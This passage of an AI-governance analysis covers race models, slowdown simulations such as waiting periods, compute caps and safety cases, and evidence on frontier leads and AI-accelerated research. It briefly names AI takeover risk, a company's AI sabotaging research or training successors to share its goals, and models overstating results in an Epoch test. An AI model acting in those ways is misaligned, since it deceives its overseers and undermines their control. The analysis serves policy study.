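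Let *L* be a state's chance of losing when both sides do the same thing. If the rival pauses, pausing is at least as good as racing when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − *e*<sup>−*B*</sup>) × *L* − 1.

If the rival races, it is at least as good when

*C* ≥ (0.85 × *W*/0.15) × (*e*<sup>*B*</sup> − 1) × *L* − 1.

For level states with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, the first formula gives 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. These are the thresholds for several cases:

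| State's position | *W* | *σ* | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Level | 0.7 | 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
| Level | 1 | 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| Ahead by 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | At any *C* | *C* above 1.4 |
| Behind by 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | *C* above 3.6 | *C* above 16.4 |

In the first row, both states race if *C* is below 1.6 (which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption) and both pause if it is above 8.9 (Safe Harmony). Between those values, either outcome is stable, as in a stag hunt (Trust). The prisoner's dilemma is one form of Preemption.

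When one state is ahead by 0.2, a fourth situation appears, called Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the follower races. It occurs when *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6. The leader already has an 88% chance of winning when both pause, so it has little to gain from the risk of racing. The follower can raise its chance from 12% to 38% by racing alone. The leader's pause doesn't make the follower stop, but the leader would rather accept this than add to the risk by racing too.

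These results conflict with the AI Futures Project's argument that China would accept a deal because it is behind. In the model, the state that is behind is harder to persuade. The conclusions differ because the deal in *AI 2040* lets China catch up, while a joint pause in the model leaves the follower with its original 12% chance.

The model assigns a joint pause a higher value than many governments would, because it assumes that one of the two states still wins, with no risk of catastrophe. A real moratorium might last for decades without producing a safe superintelligence. If a joint pause were worth nothing to either state, a state level with its rival would prefer pausing to racing alone only if *C* were above 5.7, instead of 1.6. This matches the LessWrong formula, in which a 15% chance of disaster makes waiting attractive once disaster is 5.7 times as bad as winning is good.

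Governments act on the harm they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this perception is growing. They cite polls, warnings from scientists, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the new government AI safety institutes. But they accept that there is currently limited room for a moratorium. A government gives up far less by setting up an institute than by giving up first place, so an institute is weak evidence that the government would pause.

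### More competitors

Most of these models have two players, but several companies are close to the frontier. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, so AI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

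When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects to lose from the arrival of advanced AI. Suppose five equal firms compete for a prize worth 10, with a 50% chance of a disaster that costs each of them 20. Each firm has a 10% chance of winning the prize, for an expected gain of 1, and an expected loss of 10 from disaster, so it expects −9 overall. If it left and the remaining four were just as dangerous, it would expect −10, so it stays in the race even though it would be better off if no firm raced.

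Wioletta Dziuda gave much the same explanation to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where Dziuda works. It could explain why AI executives warn about catastrophe and ask for regulation while they invest heavily in going faster. A firm could benefit from a rule that slows every firm, even though it would not benefit from slowing down alone.

According to the Harris School of Public Policy, if one firm credibly commits to slower and safer development, its competitors should respond by slowing down too. A publicly funded project that put safety first could have a similar effect. The commitment has to be credible because rivals would have no reason to slow down if the firm could quietly speed up again.

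Limits on resources are harder to judge. Giving every firm more resources always makes advanced AI arrive sooner. It also makes disaster more likely when there are more firms than the critical number, but less likely when there are fewer, because firms then spend enough of the extra on safety. A compute cap on a few leading companies could therefore delay advanced AI but make it more dangerous when it arrived. A cap on capability research alone would avoid this problem if regulators could distinguish it from safety research.

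### Why the models disagree

The models disagree most sharply about whether labs should know how far along their rivals are. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing more about rivals usually raises the risk, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that it helps to sustain pacing. The results differ because teams in the older model can't respond to one another, so a leader who learns that a rival is close has a reason to cut safety but no way to reward the rival for holding back. When firms can respond, visible progress makes breaking the agreed pace less profitable. In Gan's (2026) calibrated model, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs would even slow to a jointly agreed pace if all of them published their findings at once, because none could then get ahead.

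A government that publishes how close the race is might make companies less careful if they don't expect their rivals to match a slowdown. Once companies expect each other to take part, the same measurements could help sustain a slowdown.

The models also differ on what happens when one competitor slows down alone. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down in response to a credible commitment to do so. Gan finds that they may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what each lab has anyway. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a follower may take the leader's pause as its chance to win. A leader would need to know which of these describes its rival before using up its lead.

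Another difference is whose AI can cause the disaster. Armstrong and colleagues, Roussel's group and the LessWrong post count only the winner's, so a leader that finishes first with a safe system removes the danger for everybody. If a second, less careful developer could still cause a catastrophe afterwards, as in Intelligence Rising, a leader would gain less by being careful alone. But a state would also gain less by winning. In a comment on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author pointed out that a joint pause could therefore be the only equilibrium over a wide range of risks.

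The value of waiting also depends on how safety improves. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, so a pause always has some benefit. If safety research needs stronger models to work on, a full pause would slow it down. If it mainly needs staff and compute, a firm could shorten the wait by moving resources to it. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms know exactly where the threshold is. Real developers disagree about whether current models are above it, so one firm could regard another's normal work as cheating.

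None of the four main models includes AI that speeds up its own development. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes a constant full speed, so a cheater's hidden lead grows steadily. Once AI automated research, a few months of undetected cheating could give a far larger advantage, and a follower might find out too late to respond usefully. During a takeoff, when pacing would matter most, it would therefore be more fragile than the formulas imply.

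Copying would have the opposite effect, because a follower that depends on the leader's AI models and algorithms slows down when the leader does. The game-theory models also leave out sabotage and war, which a follower might choose instead of racing or waiting.

Finally, each state or company in these models is a single player with one set of aims. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a US president has an election to win within four years, and that short-term politics can override the country's long-term interest. A president who thinks mainly about the next election is like an impatient firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where impatience favours racing.

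## Simulations of how much time each kind of slowdown gains

To estimate how many months a rule would gain during a takeoff, a model has to include AI that speeds up its own development. Two groups of simulations include this. The AI Futures Project estimates how long particular rules would delay two milestones if companies obeyed the rules. The economist Li Gan models how fast companies would choose to develop AI, how long a country could pause before a rival overtook it, and how long two countries could keep up a joint pause.

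### How the AI Futures Model produces dates

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates a leading company's progress in three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. The project extends this trend and guesses how long the tasks would have to be for AI to replace a company's entire coding staff. It then adjusts the forecast because compute may grow more slowly, AI increasingly helps with the research, and each doubling of task length may be easier than the last.

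In the second stage, AI acquires what the project calls research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. This stage ends with the first milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researchers and can therefore automate AI research completely. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers and reaches the second milestone, which the project calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI (here, top-expert AI). This AI matches or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work, so it could do nearly all white-collar jobs.

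At every stage, the pace of research depends on coding labor, research taste and the compute available for experiments. Once AI has automated coding, adding more coding labor helps little, because experiments still have to run on a limited supply of chips. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, but good ideas also become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh that difficulty, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, and the takeoff may last only months. Otherwise, the takeoff stalls until the company has more chips.

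The project estimates a rule's effect by changing an input and comparing the resulting dates with the original ones. A waiting period makes researchers use an older AI. A compute cap leaves them fewer chips for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers.

### Estimated delays

Lifland (2026) gave the project's estimates for three measures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published the day after Amodei's second post on pacing.

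| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert AI |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | Same estimate |

Pretraining is the first and usually largest part of training a model. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that the rule stays in force throughout the takeoff. For the longer waiting period, Lifland also assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, however small, and calls this generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could gain from many small improvements without waiting.

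A simplified example shows why a short waiting period can gain more time than a longer delay to one training run. Suppose Model 1 has just finished training and each new model takes four units of research work. In a month, researchers complete half a unit with the help of Model 0, one unit with Model 1, two with Model 2 and four with Model 3. If they can use Model 1 at once, they finish Model 2 in month 4, Model 3 in month 6 and Model 4 in month 7.

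With a two-month waiting period, the researchers first have to keep using Model 0, which gets one unit of work done in that time instead of two, so Model 2 is finished a month late. They then have to work with Model 1 for two months before they may use Model 2, and the same thing happens with Model 3.

| | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting period | Month 4 | Month 6 | Month 7 |
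| Two-month waiting period for every model | Month 5 | Month 8 | Month 10 |
| Two-month waiting period for Model 1 only | Month 5 | Month 7 | Month 8 |

Each generation adds another month, so by Model 4 the total delay is longer than the waiting period. Top-expert AI comes later in the takeoff than the superhuman researcher, so more of these delays have added up by then. In the project's estimates, each day of waiting delays the superhuman researcher by roughly a day and top-expert AI by nearly two. The delay also depends on how much better each new model is. If Model 1 were no more useful to researchers than Model 0, making them wait for it would gain no time.

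A six-week delay to one pretraining run happens only once, and it doesn't stop the research. Researchers keep using their current model to test ideas, and can use the idle chips for experiments. When the run starts, it benefits from six more weeks of improvements to algorithms and data, and perhaps from more chips. The company mainly loses the extra help the new model would have given during those six weeks. Lifland thinks the modelling slightly underestimates the time lost, but even if the true figure were twice as high, the company would lose less than a week.

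### How uncertain the delays are

Lifland describes both estimates for the longer waiting period as medians of wide distributions. The AI Futures Project said when it published the model that only some of the inputs came from data and the rest were intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo didn't much trust the model to predict when coding would be automated, and he trusted it even less to predict the speed of the takeoff.

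METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives an example from February 2026 in which changing one guess, about whether each doubling of task length gets easier, could move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model can't be used to check the delays, because it treats coding and research taste as a single skill and doesn't cover what happens after AI research is automated.

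An error in the starting date affects the estimate of a delay less than it affects a forecast, because the delay is the difference between two runs with the same inputs, one with the slowdown and one without. If coding is automated a year later than expected, a 60-day waiting period might still gain about two months. An error in how much AI speeds up research doesn't cancel out, because a waiting period works by reducing that speed-up.

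An independent model, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments and that AI can't set off runaway growth through better software alone. In this model, halving compute growth halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can do. If the model is right, limits on compute would work well, but a waiting period would do much less because there would be no runaway feedback to interrupt.

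The delays are also short compared with recent changes in the forecasts. In December 2025, Lifland's median forecast for automated coding was mid-2032. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone, in 2027 if nobody slowed down, and a two-month delay might not move that date into 2028.

### Compute caps

A cap on compute for capability research can gain much more time than a waiting period of a few weeks. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that limiting this research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to put a more lasting policy in place.

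The proposal counts any compute that helps improve capabilities as research compute, even if it also helps with safety. This includes compute for experiments on algorithms and data, for training stronger models, and for running AI internally to do this work. In its example of a company's accounts, 64% of compute goes to research and 19% to serving customers. A cap of 15% would reduce the company's research compute by a factor of about 4.3. If its total compute doubled every six months, the company would reach each level of research compute a little over twelve months later than without the cap, which is close to the estimated delay.

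Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt that helps to explain why a cap works differently from a waiting period. The speed of software progress is proportional to

labor<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>,

where labor includes work by both people and AI. Cutting research compute to 23% of its former level, as in the example above, reduces the speed to 52% if labor stays the same. A waiting period reduces only labor. If an older model halved the amount of effective labor, the speed would fall to 68%.

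But AIs that do research also run on compute, and a cap covers that compute. If AI did all the labor and the company could run only 23% as much of it, labor and compute would both fall to 23%, and so would the speed of research. By this formula, a cap slows research more as AI takes over from people.

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* allows another rough check, for a cap that starts when AI automates coding. In this model, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace, compute doubles every six months, and a company at full speed uses half of its compute for research. The takeoff then runs from automated coding to top-expert AI. If *T*<sub>0</sub> is its length in months at full speed, and *T* is its length when the company uses a share *x* of its compute for research, then

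2<sup>*T*/12</sup> = 1 + √(0.5/*x*) × (2<sup>*T*<sub>0</sub>/12</sup> − 1).

With *T*<sub>0</sub> at 18 months, halving the research share to 25% lengthens the takeoff to 22.1 months. The delay is only about four months because compute keeps growing, so a slower company has more chips when it reaches each later level. Cutting the share to 15% lengthens the takeoff to about 25 months, a gain of seven months, compared with a gain of twelve months in Larsen and Dean. The two gains are not directly comparable because Larsen and Dean's cap begins in January 2027 whether or not AI has automated coding by then, and their example starts from a higher research share.

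If the takeoff would take 36 months at full speed, the same cap gains about nine months by this formula. A waiting period gains less when the takeoff is slower, because an older model is then closer to the newest one. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes this as a political advantage. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could accept a waiting period, because they would expect to lose little from it.

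### Early time and late time

Caps and waiting periods also gain time at different points in the takeoff. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half only three. A cap that halved the speed throughout would add 15 months to the first half and three to the second. A waiting period gains more time in the second half, because a nine-month-old model is nearly as useful as a new one while progress is slow but far behind when capabilities are rising fast.

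In August 2026, the AI Futures Project argued that time is more valuable late in the takeoff, because going too fast is more dangerous then and more capable AI can do more of the safety research. A long waiting period also delays the point at which a company's AI can sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. It also means the public has usually had a model for some time before the company can use it to build the next one.

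Slowing down early may also be useful if a company has poor security. Keeping its models weak for longer leaves competitors with less to steal or copy and gives the company time to improve its defences.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) is a November post by Lifland and Dean under their forum names. They judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more benefit in the long run, so they would ideally combine the two. The post also considers a freeze, during which AI above a fixed level is barred from AI research. The differences are small enough that Lifland and Dean would support whichever rule is much more politically feasible.

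Neither rule works if a company can hide some of its chips. During a waiting period, it could use its newest model on chips that nobody monitors. This is why Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, considers audited accounts of compute necessary for nearly all restrictions on research inputs, including those that don't mention compute.

### Limits tied to safety cases

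Caps and waiting periods slow a company down whether or not its work is dangerous. Under a limit tied to safety cases, the delay depends on what independent assessors conclude and how quickly the company can satisfy them. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the assessors are not convinced, the company has to stop or change its work.

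In August, the AI Futures Project thought that this kind of system would be the best form of regulation if governments could run it well. A company could go faster while the risk was low and save its delays for the dangerous part of the takeoff. It would also have a reason to choose a safer but less efficient type of AI, or to withdraw a misaligned model instead of just slowing down. In the project's example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover. Assessors might reduce that chance to about 40% with the United States still ahead of China. With three frontier companies, this would mean accepting a risk of roughly 1% a month.

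By the end of November, the project was arguing against relying on this approach for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the brakes may be weaker than expected. Judging each model separately also misses some dangers, such as the theft of a company's algorithms before the company has built anything dangerous itself.

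Westover also argues that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them to approve, and an unsafe model might go ahead with official approval. A compute cap would be cruder, but a breach would be easier for an auditor to prove. Westover would start with a six-month waiting period, a cap or both, while developing better ways to assess risk.

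Most of the weaknesses appear in both posts. In August the project had already warned about pressure on assessors, incompetent governments and the time needed to prepare. With the automation of AI research expected in 2027, there is less time to build such a system before it would have to work.

### Why companies race in Gan's model

The estimates above assume that companies follow the rules. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* instead models how fast three companies would go if each chose its own speed, and compares this with the speed that a common rule would set to maximise their joint profits. In the model, the takeoff takes 18 months when the companies race and 69 months under the common rule.

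The difference comes from how much risk a month of delay must remove to be worthwhile. Gan measures risk as a hazard that adds up over the takeoff. A total hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A month of delay is counted as worth 1% if it reduces the total hazard by 0.01.

Three things push a company to go faster:

- **Discounting.** Money earned later is worth less, by 0.25% a month. This is the only cost that a common rule has to consider, so it accepts any month of delay worth at least 0.25%.
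- **Contest.** A company that arrives earlier is more likely to win the market. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5, and at the margin this adds 2.5% a month to the benefit of speed.
- **Shared risk.** A company that slows down alone removes only a third of the risk that all three would remove together. It therefore wants a month of delay to be worth three times as much.

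Together they give 3 × (0.25% + 2.5%), or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times what a month has to be worth under the common rule.

| Case | What a month of delay must be worth | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but each company counts all the risk it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
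| Shared risk, but no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | Does not apply | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it once companies already count all the risk they add closes only 39% of the original gap. The average is 65%, or 44% if a full-speed takeoff has a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. Neither average measures real companies. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half of their compute into research, which largely builds in the conclusion that the contest matters.

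The last row is the most relevant to a partial slowdown. A one-year delay reduces the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, about two fifths of the reduction under the full common rule. The rule's remaining 39 months of delay reduce it by another 41 points. By these figures, the first year reduces the risk about twice as much per month as the later years, but still leaves the chance of catastrophe close to 50%.

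The very low research shares should not be taken literally, because the model leaves out what everyone else would gain from having advanced AI sooner, which would favour going faster. It also leaves out what companies earn from customers during the takeoff and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe, both of which would favour going slower.

The number of companies also matters. Two would take 27.7 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five would put all the compute they could into research and finish in 14.6 months, with an 81% chance. The case for coordination still holds in slower takeoffs, since removing the contest first closes most of the gap in every case Gan reports, for lengths of up to 36 months. But if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes 50% the companies' best choice, and the model has to assume a different speed.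 This limit may matter in practice, because Lifland's estimate for Plan D in *AI 2040* was about a year.

Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, under which leading AI companies accept safety audits but no limit on speed. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from going faster. It could still reduce risk if the audits led companies to do more safety work. If the share of compute spent on safety rose from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if the companies also followed a common speed rule. Safer research makes speed less dangerous, so racing companies put all of their remaining compute into capabilities. Real companies would probably respond less strongly, since they need some of that compute to serve paying customers.

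### How long a leader can pause alone

A leading country that slows down risks being overtaken by another. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and can catch up with a halted leader in 12 months. The follower would need only six months if it kept the same speed throughout, but it slows down as it gets closer because it has less left to copy.

A simplified version of the calculation assumes that the follower's own research proceeds at a constant rate and that copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If *u* is the initial ratio of copying to the follower's own research, the time to catch up is

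(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

times the original lead. When copying supplies about 80% of the follower's progress, *u* is 3.9 and the result is 2, so a lead of six months allows a pause of 12. In the first six months the follower covers about 4.1 months' worth of the gap, and in the next six it covers the remaining 1.9. A follower that did no copying would catch up in exactly six months.

The 12 months are an assumption. The AI Futures Project had estimated that the US lead was four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan took both estimates as given and calculated how much copying they imply. In the full simulation, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. If the lead is only the 93 days that Raschka measured and copying is equally important, the simplified formula gives a pause of about six months.

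A leader that continues a little research can stay ahead much longer than one that stops. In Gan's model, it needs only 0.86% of its compute to stay ahead indefinitely, but this assumes a weak follower that would progress at 13% of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability. Parrack puts the US advantage in compute at nine to one. In Gan's model, a follower with a ninth of the leader's compute that was otherwise just as good at research would progress at a third of the leader's speed, and the leader would need to use at least 5.6% of its compute to stay ahead.

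Gan estimates an 80% chance of a global catastrophe if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both do. So a leader acting alone gets almost all the benefit of a joint pause of the same length. But a joint pause can last longer, and a 24-month one lowers the chance to 7%.

These results depend heavily on what happens when the first country finishes its takeoff. Gan assumes that this country also removes the danger from the other country's AI, for example by using its own AI for defence. If the follower stays dangerous until it has completed its own takeoff, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month joint pause is 79% instead of 7%. Gan also made an assumption about the value of safety research, setting it so that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk of a full-speed takeoff from 75% to 40%, as in the AI Futures Project's example.

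The choice of rule also matters when the follower keeps racing. In Gan's simulation, a limit on monthly risk and a waiting period both make the leader's own AI safer but raise the risk of a catastrophe somewhere in the world, because they slow the leader late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability. Requiring minimum shares of compute for customers and safety spreads the delay more evenly. This is a reason to doubt the AI Futures Project's view that time gained late in the takeoff is the most valuable, at least for a country acting alone.

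### How long two countries can pause together

If both countries stop capability research, the gap between them stays the same. But their compute keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the less time a follower that secretly broke the agreement would need to reach the leader. In Gan's model, it would need 12 months if it broke the agreement at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The leader has to discover the breach and respond within that time.

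An agreement holds if both countries accept enough monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if it is caught and the race resumes. If the probability of being caught in time is *p*, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1.0 × *p*. This equals 2.5 when *p* is about 32%, so any higher chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. Near that threshold, however, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

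Inspectors with less time must detect breaches at a higher rate to keep the same 32% chance of catching one, and that costs more. Each country gains 1.5 more from cooperating than from racing, so it won't pay more than that for monitoring. At the assumed price, the deal stops being worthwhile once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

If both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, the pause can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need 4.4 months to catch up, and the two countries couldn't sustain a pause even at first at the original monitoring cost. They also couldn't sustain one with a 93-day lead if it gave the leader about six months.

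Gan says there is no evidence on how much countries value survival and control, so the dates illustrate a mechanism rather than predict how long a real pause would last. The dates also depend on the assumption that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats, and the agreement could end sooner if that window also shrinks. Racing remains an equilibrium even when an agreement is possible.

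The agreement may be less fragile than it looks in the model, which counts being overtaken as a serious loss. A leader that waited out a 36-month pause would still reach top-expert AI first, in month 39.6. Falling behind temporarily would matter mainly if the follower could use its lead before then, for example in a cyberattack.

The pause in *AI 2040*'s Plan A is meant to last five years, nearly twice as long as the longest of these three estimates. In Gan's model, the two countries could pause for longer than that estimate if they made monitoring even cheaper, or combined cheaper monitoring with verified safety research. Limiting the growth of compute during the pause would also help, because that growth shortens the time to respond.

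## Data on the assumptions behind a continued race

The simulations take leads, compute and research speeds as given. Like most of the scenarios and game-theory models, they depend on several assumptions about the world:

1. Competitors are so close together that a developer that slows down could soon lose its place.
2. AI speeds up its own development, which makes a few months' lead valuable.
3. The leaders of the United States and China both want superintelligence, and want it first.
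4. Investors and customers keep paying for more compute.
5. Developers make AI safer when they have more time.

The race could go on if extra time did nothing for safety, but there would be much less reason to slow it.

### How close the competitors are

The best estimate of the gap between the leading US companies is still Lifland and Kokotajlo's, which put it at zero to two months at the end of 2025. Outsiders can compare only the models that companies release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. So a company could be further ahead than its public models suggest, and its rivals might not know.

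Analysts mostly measure China's lag using open-weight models, since Chinese developers publish many of their best models. Raschka counts the days since a public proprietary model first matched an open-weight model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Several earlier flagship releases were roughly two to six months behind at launch, so the estimate depends a good deal on which model is measured and when.

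Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines many tests into one index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

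| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Overall score, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

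The difference between public and private benchmarks matters most here. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so private benchmarks are probably the better guide to how well it performs on new problems. AI research consists largely of new problems, and the US lead in that work may be longer than three or four months.

All these figures measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. A leader deciding whether to slow down needs to know how long the followers would take to reach its present position, which can be a shorter time. In Mozilla's data, the best closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models do, and task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At their current rate, open models would reach the closed models' present level in about 3.1 months. If both trends continued, open models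 would catch up in about 11 months even without a slowdown. That is unlikely if open models are improving quickly by copying closed ones, because they will have less to copy as they get closer.

The gap in compute is much larger. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimated from satellite images, cooling equipment and other evidence that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia had as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The data center is one of China's largest, but Epoch AI put its computing power at about 7% of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's data center is projected to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about three quarters more in a little over a year. Gan's model, by comparison, assumes that the leaders' compute doubles every six months.

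Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data fast enough. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying these figures gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total computing output in 2026 and 100 times in 2028, so its lead in output shrinks much less than its lead in memory.

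Those ratios compare only two chipmakers. Chinese companies also use imported chips and chips from other domestic makers, and Nvidia sells to many countries, which helps explain why Parrack puts the US advantage in compute at only nine to one. The US government could also shrink that advantage by allowing more chip exports. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

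China has stayed within a few months of the leaders with far less compute. Keeping up may get harder once AI does most of the research, because how many AI researchers a company can run at once depends on its chips. The US advantage during a takeoff would then be larger than today's gap between models suggests, unless China obtained many more chips or kept copying American models.

If China is eight to ten months behind, US companies that slowed down together could give up more than half a year and still be ahead, without any agreement with Beijing. A US company slowing down alone would gain little from China's lag. If the lag is closer to two months, even a slowdown rule for all US companies would have to be very mild unless China joined almost at once.

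### How much AI speeds up its own development

Companies' own figures show AI taking over a growing share of research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs but a 75% failure rate at writing the complex code that runs finished models. By September, OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

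Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the share of work Claude led doesn't show how well it did that work.

More work by AI doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Thomas Kwa of METR wrote a post examining how much Anthropic's researchers gain from AI, and the discussion of it suggests that easier coding lets a team test many more ideas, but the team may find good ones about as often as before. Also, if coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing can replace the other half, even instant coding can only double the researcher's output.

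In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested the other half more directly by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but already knew of the method. A test of one method can't measure research ability in general, but these models were much worse at finding a new idea than the completion rates for everyday research tasks would suggest.

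METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by measuring the outcome instead of the tasks. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on models, compute and staffing. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate based on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from every developer included, the figure was 1.4. METR thought the difference might arise because Anthropic's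 earlier scores had been too low, or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than others.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check much of the evidence behind them.

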